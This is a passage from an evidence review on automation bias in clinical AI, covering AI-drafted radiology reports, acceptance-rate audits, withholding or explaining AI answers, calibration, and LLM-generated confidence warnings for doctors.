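| Novices: time with eyes fixed on the X-ray | 28.4 s | 16.5 s | 8.8 s |
| More experienced readers: time with eyes fixed on the X-ray | 8.1 s | 6.1 s | 6.5 s |

The template asked only about heart size, congestion, fluid, cloudy areas and partly collapsed areas of lung. Whether it was empty or prefilled by the AI, readers concentrated on the regions it covered and looked less at the tops of the lungs and at structures outside the heart and lungs. Their gaze did not differ significantly between the two versions, so the list of questions probably narrowed the search more than the AI's answers did. A draft report might also narrow the search, since it too covers only some findings.

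Readers agreed more with the experts when they used the AI, but the score counted only the findings on the template. A reader who overlooked a broken rib or a tumour at the top of a lung would have lost no points. The fixed order of the sessions may also explain some of the gain, because readers had seen every X-ray twice before they used the AI.

Readers also relied on the AI too little. The AI alone had a kappa of 0.81, so readers would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. The researchers had described the AI to them as a "work in progress", and six of the eight readers reported low trust in it.

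### Draft reports in live use

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied AI-drafted reports in ordinary care at a US health system with 12 hospitals. The health system's own AI program drafted a report for each X-ray within seconds, using the image, one earlier image and the reason for the examination. Radiologists could load the draft into their reporting software and edit it. The researchers compared 11,980 reports made this way with 11,980 that the same radiologists had written before they started using the program.

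The average time per report fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. Radiologists who did not use the program showed no change over the same period, so a general speed-up is unlikely to explain the drop. But the study was not randomised, and radiologists may have loaded the draft more often for straightforward X-rays.

Before signing, the radiologists made about 31 word changes for every 100 words in the draft for a typical chest X-ray, and about 63 for other X-rays. These figures are a weak measure of safety, because correcting "left" to "right" changes far fewer words than rewriting a sentence to suit personal taste.

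Other radiologists rated the quality of 800 of the reports, half of them written with AI drafts, without knowing which were which. They scored clinical accuracy from 1 (disagreement with most of the report) to 4 (all findings appropriately described). Ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups.

### Whether the ratings could have detected shared misses

The raters could record omissions, so they could have noticed a finding that both the AI and the radiologist had missed. But like the radiologists, they started from a finished text. If the draft left out a nodule and the radiologist signed it unchanged, the report gave the rater no more reason to look for it than the draft had given the radiologist. The raters had the advantage of knowing that their task was to find errors, but the study had no outside reference standard, such as a CT scan or follow-up, to reveal what they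 overlooked.

There were also too few ratings to detect a moderate increase in serious misses. Suppose radiologists miss something serious in 3% of reports without drafts and 4.5% with them. In two groups of 400 reports, that would be 12 and 18 reports, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A simple comparison would need about 2,500 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase, or about 4,250 if the raters noticed only 60% of the misses. With 400 in each group, the rate would have to rise from 3% to over 7% for the same chance of detection.

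Disagreement among the raters made small differences even harder to detect. They were unanimous about the accuracy of 61% of the reports, and their overall agreement was about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Kendall's W). The ratings are therefore good evidence that AI drafts did not make reports much worse, but serious misses could have become 50% more common without the study detecting it.

Huang and colleagues also counted addenda, the corrections that radiologists add to signed reports. There were 16 before the program and 17 with it, or about 0.14% of reports in each group. Radiologists write an addendum only when someone notices an error. In the Mayo Clinic study of chest X-ray reports, senior reviewers confirmed a critical error in 1.2% of the original reports, about nine times the addendum rate. If errors were similarly common in the reports Huang and colleagues studied, most never led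 to an addendum.

The study's test for collapsed lungs had a related weakness. Software searched the draft reports for 97,651 X-rays for unexpected collapsed lungs that needed urgent attention, and flagged 24 of the 33 cases, a sensitivity of 72.7%. But those 33 cases came from the radiologists' final reports, so they would not include a collapsed lung that both the draft and the radiologist missed.

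The same test showed how a draft can catch a person's mistake. An emergency department sent one patient home because a preliminary reading had missed a large collapsed lung. It called the patient back six hours later, after a senior radiologist saw the collapse. The software had flagged the X-ray, but staff did not see its alerts because the hospital was only testing it.

### Drafts with planted errors

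In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) had one radiologist and two trainees report on 20 chest CT scans. Each reader edited drafts written by GPT-4 for half of the scans and an all-normal template for the others. GPT-4 wrote the drafts by inserting the findings of the original reports into a standard template. In half of the drafts, it also introduced one to three errors, such as a false finding or an omission, so the researchers knew exactly what a careful reader should correct.

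The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the draft. An experienced radiologist then looked for clinically significant errors in the signed reports and found an average of 0.27 per report with drafts and 0.38 without. That is about 8 errors in 30 reports compared with 11 in 29, a difference that could be due to chance.

These averages do not show that readers caught the planted errors, and Acosta and colleagues do not report how many remained in the signed reports. The other drafts repeated a radiologist's original findings, so they should have helped readers avoid mistakes. If the 15 or so reports based on sound drafts contained 1 error and the 15 based on flawed drafts contained 7, the average would still be 0.27. The researchers found no significant difference between either kind of draft and the template, but 15 reports are too few to detect anything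 but a very large effect.

The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, whether true or false. The highlighting may have helped readers check false findings, but it could not reveal findings that GPT-4 had left out. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a radiology AI company.

In a simulation, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary-care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

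*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal properly with each error, and that 7 to 9 (35% to 45%) sent the flawed draft unedited. So 4 to 8 doctors edited each flawed draft without fixing the error. A hospital that treats any edit as proof of checking would wrongly conclude that these doctors had reviewed the draft carefully.

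The doctors' opinions were no better a guide, since 90% considered the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe. However, no patient's care depended on the replies, so doctors may be more careful in practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live trials doctors seldom used such drafts and almost always had to edit the ones they used. Checking a reply to a patient also differs from checking a report on a scan, because a doctor compares the reply with the patient's record and her own knowledge, while a radiologist has to search an image.

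### What a rising acceptance rate means

Hospitals can easily measure the acceptance rate, the share of drafts that radiologists sign unchanged. Hong and colleagues (2025) tracked it in *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*. Five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays in seven batches, with drafts from a research program called KARA-CXR. Over the experiment, the acceptance rate rose from 54.6% to 60.2% and the reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*.

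An easier mix of X-rays is unlikely to explain the 5.6-percentage-point rise in the overall acceptance rate. Radiologists accepted 68.9% of drafts for normal X-rays and 52.6% for abnormal ones, so the share of normal X-rays would have had to grow by about 34 percentage points to produce that rise. If the program also stayed the same, the radiologists must have changed how they used it.

Hong's radiologists may have stopped rewriting sentences that were already adequate. In a separate study, a panel of chest radiologists considered more than 85% of KARA-CXR's reports acceptable (AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*). The patients and criteria differed, but the gap between 85% and the 55% in Hong's study suggests that Hong's radiologists initially changed many drafts they could safely have signed. They may also have begun to check less. Hong and colleagues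 warn that greater comfort with the drafts did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports, and call for studies of whether long exposure changes what radiologists accept.

The invented figures below show how the acceptance rate can rise from 56% to 62% for three different reasons. Each row describes 1,000 drafts.

| | Drafts with an important error | Of these, corrected | Sound drafts reworded | Signed unchanged | Errors signed |
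|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 300 | 240 (80%) | 200 | 560 | 60 |
| Later, if drafts improve | 225 | 180 (80%) | 200 | 620 | 45 |
| Later, if checking weakens | 300 | 180 (60%) | 200 | 620 | 120 |
| Later, if radiologists reword less | 300 | 240 (80%) | 140 | 620 | 60 |

The correction rate is the share of drafts with an important error in which the radiologist corrected it, and it distinguishes better drafts from weaker checking. It stays at 80% if the drafts improve and falls to 60% if checking weakens. The number of errors signed matters more to patients, but it can hide weaker checking. If the drafts improved so much that only 150 contained an error, radiologists who corrected 60% of them would still sign 60 errors, the same number as at first.

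A random audit can measure the share of AI draft errors that clinicians correct if it samples from all drafts, including those signed unchanged, and if the auditors write their own reports without seeing the draft or the signed version. Comparing the three reports then shows which errors the draft contained and which remained in the signed version, except for any that the auditors also made.

A hospital would need about 80 flawed drafts from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60%. That means sampling about 270 drafts per period if 30% contain an important error, or about 1,600 if 5% do.

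An average can also hide differences between radiologists. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent* describes another experiment by Hong's group, in which five radiologists read chest X-rays with and without drafts. Without drafts, their sensitivity ranged from 54.2% to 80.7% and their specificity from 84.9% to 93.4%. With drafts, the ranges narrowed to 71.1–80.8% and 85.2–87.3%. The radiologist with the lowest sensitivity must have gained at least 16.9 percentage points, and the one with the highest specificity must have lost at least 6.1.

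Pressure to work faster may also raise the acceptance rate. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2026) tested a program that suggests the next few words while a radiologist types. Of the three radiologists who tried it, the one who accepted 68% of the suggestions wrote 27% faster than without the program. The one who accepted 41% was 9% slower, though that difference could be due to chance. If this pattern holds generally, a department that rewards speed will also reward acceptance, whether or not the suggestions are right. The researchers measured quality only by automatic scores comparing the texts with the original reports, so they could not tell whether the fastest radiologist had accepted more errors.

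### An order for checking a draft

These findings suggest the following procedure for a radiologist who edits a draft:

1. Read the image and any earlier scans, and note the findings, before opening the draft.
2. Compare the notes with the draft and add whatever is missing.
3. Check every measurement and every comparison with an earlier scan.
4. Check the place, severity and certainty of each remaining finding, and delete any that the image does not support.
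5. Correct the wording last.

The evidence for reading the image first is indirect. Readers in Khoobi's study looked less at regions that the template did not cover, and readers in Taib's study found fewer of the cancers that a program had left unmarked. Radiologists who make notes before seeing the draft can also compare the two to find what the draft omits.

The review of clinical notes and the Mayo Clinic study, in which omissions were the AI's main weakness, support checking for omissions before wording. An editor who starts with the wording may also feel that she has reviewed the report once it reads well, though none of these studies tested this.

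Comparisons and measurements need checking because AI drafts often contain invented ones. Lim and colleagues' raters noted unsupported details, including comparisons with earlier scans, in 17% of their ratings of one program's reports. Hong estimates that 15% to 20% of all generated reports contain invented or unsupported statements (RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*). A department should therefore find out whether its program receives earlier scans, because without them a draft has no basis for calling a finding "unchanged".

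All this evidence is about the errors that the steps are meant to catch. It doesn't show whether radiologists who follow the procedure catch more of them. A department could test this by planting errors in draft reports and randomly assigning radiologists to follow the procedure or work as usual.

The procedure would use up some of the time that drafts save, but perhaps not most of it. In Khoobi's experiment, drafts saved 63 seconds per X-ray, 51 from the empty template and 12 from the AI's answers. Much of the saving may therefore come from typing less, which a radiologist would still do if she searched the whole image first.

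### Status with the US regulator

In 2026 the FDA granted breakthrough designation to at least two programs that draft radiology reports. This status gives a company closer contact with the agency and faster review, but it is not permission to sell the product. The first was Aidoc's First Read, which drafts text for chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026)). Aidoc announced the designation in June.

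The second came in November, for a program by Harrison.ai that also uses earlier images and the patient's history. According to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the program is investigational and neither cleared nor approved, and only 16% of devices with this designation have ever received permission to go on sale.

Harrison.ai also reports that its drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. In its internal tests, the drafts included on average 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. Both the drafts and the radiologist missed the other 37%, so a radiologist who used the draft could easily miss them again. The announcement gives no figure for how often an omission in the draft led radiologists to overlook an abnormality they would have seen alone.

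As of early December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have cleared a program that drafts whole reports from images. It cleared a chest X-ray program by DeepHealth in September, but that program marks suspected abnormalities and does not write the report (Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026)).

In June 2026, HOPPR began selling Presto, which drafts radiology reports by inserting findings from AI models chosen by the practice into each radiologist's usual template (Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026)). If none of the chosen models is designed to detect rib fractures, no draft will mention one, and a radiologist can allow for that only if she knows which conditions the models cover.

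## Choosing when and how the AI's answer is shown

A hospital's software could hide the AI's answer until the radiologist has recorded her own, so that she doesn't have to rely on self-discipline to read the image first. Settings like this change how clinicians use an AI without changing the AI itself. A hospital or vendor can also choose whether the program withholds doubtful answers, shows a confidence level or includes an explanation.

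### Answering before or after seeing the AI

A clinician who answers before seeing the AI's answer has to search the image without knowing what the AI marked, which should prevent some omission errors. This order also gives the hospital the two separate answers it needs for an audit. But the clinician can still abandon a correct answer after seeing the AI's.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared showing people the AI's answer before and after they gave their own. They asked 153 primary-care doctors to diagnose skin diseases from photographs, and 623 members of the public to tell melanoma from harmless moles. Some participants answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. The others saw the AI's answer from the start and later reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between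 the two orders for either the doctors or the public, although the doctors' results were too imprecise to rule out a difference of several percentage points.

The order may still have affected how many people followed the AI's mistakes. Xu and colleagues measured the share of participants who were wrong in every case where the AI was wrong. Seeing the AI's answer first raised this share by an average of 8.4 percentage points among the public, which could be due to chance, and by 19 points among doctors who also received a written explanation.

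This count is a poor measure of how much the doctors deferred to the AI. Without AI, their first-choice diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, and each doctor saw about two or three wrong AI answers. Even if all the doctors had ignored the AI, roughly three-quarters would have been wrong in all of those cases.

A study led by the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane found that making their own reading first gave radiologists little protection against wrong AI advice. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one BI-RADS category without telling them. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it first. When they saw it after their own reading, they changed a correct rating to match it in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%).

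The two figures measure slightly different things. Some of the 65 readings would have been wrong without any advice, while the 61 include only readings that the radiologist first got right. If radiologists working alone were right in about 86% of the 180 readings, as they were on the mammograms with unaltered advice, they switched to a wrong answer in about 39% of the readings they had first got right. The study scored radiologists' ratings, not how they searched the images, so it does not show whether answering first prevents omissions.

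In a third experiment, seeing the AI's answer first had some advantages. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%. Those who saw it second scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. The 3-point difference between the final scores could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

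These results are compatible if showing the answer early gives it more influence. GPT-4 alone scored 87% in Everett's trial, and the researchers planted no errors, so more influence mostly helped. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards. Doctors who have already committed to an answer may therefore resist correct advice as well as incorrect advice.

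Everett's trial also showed that when the clinician answers first, their answer can influence the AI's. Doctors in the AI-second group pasted their own answers into the program along with the case. In 48% of the sampled cases, the AI's answer then included all three of the doctor's diagnoses, compared with 3% when the AI had answered first. Instructions to disregard the doctor's answer did not always work. A doctor could mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. To avoid this, the software should generate the AI's answer from the case alone and hide it until the doctor has answered.

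Answering before seeing the AI's answer may take longer. Everett's AI-second group averaged 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the AI-first group, though the difference could be due to chance. In screening, the added time could be greater, because much of the time AI saves comes from radiologists spending less time searching unmarked images. A busy radiologist could also glance at the image and record "normal" just to reveal the AI's answer, since software that requires an answer cannot make her search the image.

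The argument for having clinicians answer before they see the AI's answer is therefore strongest when they have to search an image and the hospital does not know how often the AI misses disease. It is weaker for written cases in which the AI is known to be more accurate than the clinician.

### Withholding doubtful answers

A program can also show only some of its answers, which researchers call selective prediction. If it withholds the answers most likely to be wrong, clinicians cannot follow them. Developers usually estimate the benefit by assuming clinicians will decide the withheld cases as they would without AI.

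*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients. The cases were based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or a combination of these. Each condition has its own standard treatment, so clinicians made three treatment decisions per patient. The AI scored each condition from 0 to 100.

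Each clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The program showed one group every score, but for the other group it replaced the wrong scores with a message that "the model defers to you". The researchers also hid some correct scores, about 11% of those withheld, to imitate an imperfect system. The table shows results for the conditions on which the program withheld its score or would have withheld it.

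| | No AI | AI score shown | AI score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians omitted | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

(The rows come from separate statistical models, so the two error rates do not add up exactly to the overall accuracy.)

Withholding wrong scores eliminated almost all of the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. It was clearly better than showing the wrong scores, with 14 points less overtreatment and 1 point more undertreatment. It was worse than having no AI, because clinicians omitted 11 points more of the needed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in these patients.

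They suggest that clinicians may have assumed a patient did not have a condition if the program showed no score for it, or that conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily and so seemed more likely. If a program shows a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia, a doctor may decide that heart failure explains a patient's breathlessness and not give antibiotics.

Simple precautions did not prevent this. Before starting, clinicians had to confirm that a score could be withheld whether the program had classified the patient as having the condition or not. The survey also required them to estimate the likelihood of each condition separately, so a form that makes clinicians consider every condition is probably not enough.

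Experience with decision-support tools might limit the increase in omitted treatments when scores are withheld. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, the rate of omitted treatments was 13 points higher with withheld scores than without AI, compared with 2 points higher among the 78 who had. But the experienced group was also older and included a larger share of physicians, and the researchers did not test whether the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

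An earlier study of wildlife images, which Jabbour and colleagues cite, found that withholding the AI's wrong answers did reduce their harm. In that study, people saw either all of the AI's output for a case or none of it. A hospital might therefore do better to hide every score for a patient when one is doubtful, rather than hiding only the doubtful one. However, this would also withhold useful advice, and nobody has compared the two approaches in clinicians.

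A real program would also be worse at selecting which answers to withhold. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses and hid every wrong score, but a program in use has to rely on its own estimate of uncertainty, so it would still show errors that it rated as certain. Suppose a program is wrong in 55 of 1,000 cases and withholds its 100 least certain answers, which include 35 of the errors. Clinicians then see 900 answers, of which 20 are wrong. The error rate they see falls from about one in 18 to one in 45, which may lead them to trust the remaining errors more.

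### Showing how confident the AI is

A program can show every answer with the probability that it is right. A clinician can then check a 60% answer closely and spend less time on a 98% one. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch suggests showing these probabilities to reduce automation bias.

This helps only if the probabilities are well calibrated, since an overconfident program would direct the clinician's attention away from many of its errors. Even good probabilities may not help if clinicians misuse them. In Agarwal's study, radiologists were no more accurate on average when they saw the AI's probabilities.

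To check calibration, a hospital groups the AI's answers by their stated probability and counts how many patients in each group have the disease. Testing only some of the patients can badly distort the result. Suppose an AI gives 100 patients a 30% probability of cancer, and 30 of them have it. Doctors order biopsies for the 40 who worry them most and find 24 cancers. The cancer rate among biopsied patients is 60%, so the AI seems to have greatly underestimated the risk, although 30% was correct for the full 100.

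An AI's probabilities are hardest to check when they are low, which is also when clinicians are most likely to stop searching for the disease. If an AI gives thousands of patients a 1% probability, a hospital would have to check about 1,000 of them at random to have an 80% chance of detecting that the true rate was 2%. When the only reference standard is expert opinion, the hospital can check only whether the probabilities match that opinion.

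Calibration also depends on the patients. Suppose engineers calibrated a program at a clinic where 10% of patients had a disease. If the program gives a scan a 50% probability of disease, the scan has raised the odds ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1. In a screening service where only 2% of people have the disease, the same scan would imply a probability of about 16%, but the program would still display 50% unless someone recalibrated it.

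A hospital without enough confirmed diagnoses could show a ranking instead of a probability, such as "among the 5% of scans on which the program is least certain". It can calculate this ranking without knowing who is ill. But the ranking will help clinicians find the program's errors only if those errors are concentrated among its uncertain answers, and checking that requires confirmed diagnoses.

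### Warnings from other AI models

Another option is to have other models rate the AI's answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 doctors with training in AI. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberately inserted, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a red, orange or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models.

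The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Flawed recommendations had lowered scores by about 14 points in Qazi's first trial, so the benefit may be substantial, although the ChatGPT version and the doctors were different. The same group received both the general accuracy figure and the rating of each case, so we can't tell which helped more. The score also combines cases with sound and flawed recommendations, so the warnings might have led doctors to reject more of the flawed ones or to work more carefully on every case.

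The trial's registry entry, filed by Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes how the researchers planned to set the lights. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 would each give a confidence rating. The light would be red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three ratings were 100%, and orange otherwise. GPT-5.1 had also written the recommendations, so its rating was not an independent opinion.

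This may have mattered little in the trial, because the researchers had inserted the errors, and GPT-5.1 could detect a planted error as easily as the other models could. But if GPT-5.1 made an error on its own, the symptom or test result that misled it could mislead it again when it rated its answer. Models from other companies might make the same mistake, because they are given the same case description and were probably trained on many of the same texts.

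An invented example shows how much shared errors could matter. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and each of three models is fully confident in 20% of the wrong ones. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, all three will be fully confident in only about 1 of the 100, and that one will get a green light. If 600 of the correct recommendations also get a green light, about one green light in 600 is wrong.

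Suppose instead that all three models make the same mistake as the AI on 30 of its 100 wrong recommendations, and that their mistakes on the other 70 are unrelated. About 31 wrong recommendations then get a green light, and these make up one in 20 of all green lights. A green light looks the same to the doctor in both situations, but in the second the doctor is falsely reassured about almost a third of the AI's errors.

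Before a hospital introduces such warnings, it can test them on stored cases with confirmed diagnoses. It would count how many of the AI's own errors, as opposed to planted ones, get a green light. It should also count the correct answers that get a red light, since these could lead doctors to reject good advice.

### Explaining the answer

Checking an AI's explanation can take a clinician less time than repeating the whole task. If a program flags a mammogram as suspicious and a heatmap shows that it responded mainly to a skin fold, the radiologist can quickly reject the answer. But an explanation can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. If the program misses a tumour, a heatmap may draw the radiologist's attention away from the tumour by highlighting other parts of the image.

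Pesapane's study found a large benefit from heatmaps of the regions that had influenced the AI. The six radiologists read the mammograms without AI, then with it, and finally with the AI and heatmaps, at least a month apart. When they saw the altered advice first, they followed it in 36.1% of readings without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. The share of readings in which they changed a correct rating to match the altered advice fell from 33.9% to 17.2%. The least experienced radiologists improved most, from 41.7% to 20.0% when they saw the advice first.

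The study's adjusted estimates show a smaller effect. AuntMinnieEurope reports odds ratios of 0.56 when the advice was shown first and 0.61 when it was shown second. Applied to the rates without heatmaps, these imply a fall to about 24% with heatmaps in both cases.

It is not obvious how heatmaps could fully explain such a fall. The altered ratings were wrong by one category, and a heatmap shows where the program found something, not how suspicious it was. The heatmaps may still have reflected the AI's original rating and so sometimes contradicted the altered one, which might have led a radiologist to notice that something was wrong. With an AI's own errors, the heatmap and the rating would come from the same calculation and would be less likely to conflict.

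An earlier experiment by Jabbour's group, published in 2023, found almost no benefit from explanations. Clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases with chest X-rays. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that their accuracy was 73% without AI and 61.7% with a systematically biased AI. Explanations based on the X-ray raised accuracy with the biased AI only to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. With the standard AI, accuracy was 75.9% without explanations and 77.4% with them. Two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that an AI could be systematically biased against particular groups of patients, so many may not have known what to look for.

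Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays: the AI's answer and confidence alone, a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how the AI's advice changed the public's accuracy.

| Display | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
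| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Every type of explanation made people more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and written explanations had the strongest effect. They still produced the largest overall gain, because the AI was right in 10 of the 12 cases each person saw. At these rates, written explanations would lead to more correct answers than the AI's answer alone as long as the AI was wrong in less than about 42% of cases. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) also reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

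By contrast, wrong advice barely changed the primary-care doctors' accuracy with any display. They gained most from the AI's answer without an explanation, though the difference between that display and the written explanation could be due to chance. The doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better with written explanations than without AI, which can help them recognize when they are likely to be wrong and ask for a second opinion.

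Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors' expertise protected them from the AI's errors. The evidence for this is weak because the doctors' first choice was right in only 11.5% of cases without AI. Wrong advice could therefore have lowered their accuracy by about 11.5 points at most, and by less if the AI tended to fail on difficult cases. The public's accuracy started at 69.7%, so wrong advice could have lowered it much more.

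The doctors also used too little of the AI's correct advice. With AI, their first choice was right in about 33% of cases, while the AI was right in about 80%. The correct diagnosis was among their top three in about 60%, so many of them probably added the AI's suggestion to their list without ranking it first. Someone who is slow to accept any advice will also resist wrong advice, even without recognising that it is wrong.

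Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the doctors did. This supports the idea that experts defer less, but the students could have been more willing to follow the AI without being worse at judging its answers.

### Why studies of explanations disagree

Two further experiments suggest that the form of an explanation matters. Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 difficult cases with scans. Some radiologists worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification.

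Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The other two displays, a plain answer and a list of diagnoses, brought no significant improvement. The researchers conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors. But when GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain answer. With the list of diagnoses, they followed the wrong first suggestion in 80.0% of cases.

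The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the plain answer therefore came mostly from correct advice. With step-by-step reasoning, 80% of GPT-4's diagnoses were right, compared with 75% for the plain answer. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. When they instead kept only the cases in which all the formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage was no longer significant.

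Lists of possible diagnoses may be risky because they look complete. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a doctor who sees five named diagnoses may stop thinking of others, even if none of the five fits the patient well.

AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global* describes a comparison of two other formats. Local explanations point to features of the patient's own image, while global ones, according to RSNA, show typical examples of the disease. When the AI was right, doctors' accuracy was 92.8% with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6% with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Doctors also spent less time considering advice with local explanations, which is consistent with accepting it more readily.

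The table compares what happened after wrong advice with and without explanations. The rows use different measures, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pesapane, heatmaps: altered advice followed when shown first | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| Jabbour, explanations based on the X-ray: accuracy with biased AI | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Xu and colleagues, heatmaps: fall in the public's accuracy | 14.6 points | 15.3 points |
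| Xu and colleagues, written explanations: fall in the public's accuracy | 14.6 points | 21.1 points |
| Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning: wrong diagnosis followed | 30.6% | 30.4% |
| Spitzer and colleagues, list of diagnoses: wrong diagnosis followed | 30.6% | 80.0% |

Among these experiments, explanations greatly reduced over-reliance only in Pesapane's, which was also the only one where everyone saw the explanations last. By then, the radiologists had read every mammogram twice and had worked with an AI that was wrong at least 30% of the time. They may have become more suspicious of the AI or better at rating these images. The heatmaps might also have helped, but the study cannot separate these effects. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, an earlier study with four radiologists, also began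 with readings without AI, so practice could have influenced its result.

Repeating the no-heatmap session at the end would be a simple test of whether the heatmaps caused the improvement. If the radiologists still followed only about 18% of the altered advice, the heatmaps were not responsible. Varying the order of the sessions between radiologists would be a better test.

Xu's participants saw heatmaps, as Pesapane's did, but followed wrong advice about as often with them as without them, so the type of explanation does not account for Pesapane's result. The type does seem to matter for text explanations, since a list of diagnoses did much more harm than step-by-step reasoning.

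Differences between the tasks are harder to rule out. A heatmap adds little to a photograph of a mole, which has one obvious place to look, but it can direct attention to one part of a large mammogram. The errors also differed. Pesapane's team changed ratings by one category at intervals that seemed random to the radiologists, while Jabbour's AI was systematically biased. A biased AI may repeat a plausible mistake, which gives a clinician less reason to doubt any one answer.

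Explanations can still be useful when the AI's advice is correct. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis*, explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points compared with AI without them. But average accuracy can rise even as over-reliance increases, as happened among the members of the public in Xu's study. On present evidence, a hospital should not rely on heatmaps or written explanations to protect clinicians from an AI's errors.

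### Errors that each choice can reduce or add

Some of the effects below are inferences from how clinicians search or weigh advice, and the table labels those that no experiment described here has tested directly.

| Choice | Error it can reduce | Error it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician answers before seeing the AI | Omission errors from searching less (untested) | Under-reliance on correct advice |
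| Clinician sees the AI from the start | Clinician's own errors, if the AI is more accurate | Omission errors where the AI marks nothing; more deference to wrong answers |
| Program withholds doubtful answers | Commission errors, such as unneeded treatment | Missed conditions where the program is silent; more trust in its remaining errors (untested) |
| Program shows a probability | Over-reliance on uncertain answers, if the probability is well calibrated | Over-reliance on confident errors |
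| Other models rate the answer | Over-reliance on errors those models recognise | Over-reliance on errors they share; under-reliance after false warnings (both untested) |
| Heatmap | Over-reliance, in one study with a fixed reading order | Omission errors if it draws attention away from a lesion (untested) |
| Written reasoning | Under-reliance on correct advice | Over-reliance, especially among people without medical training |
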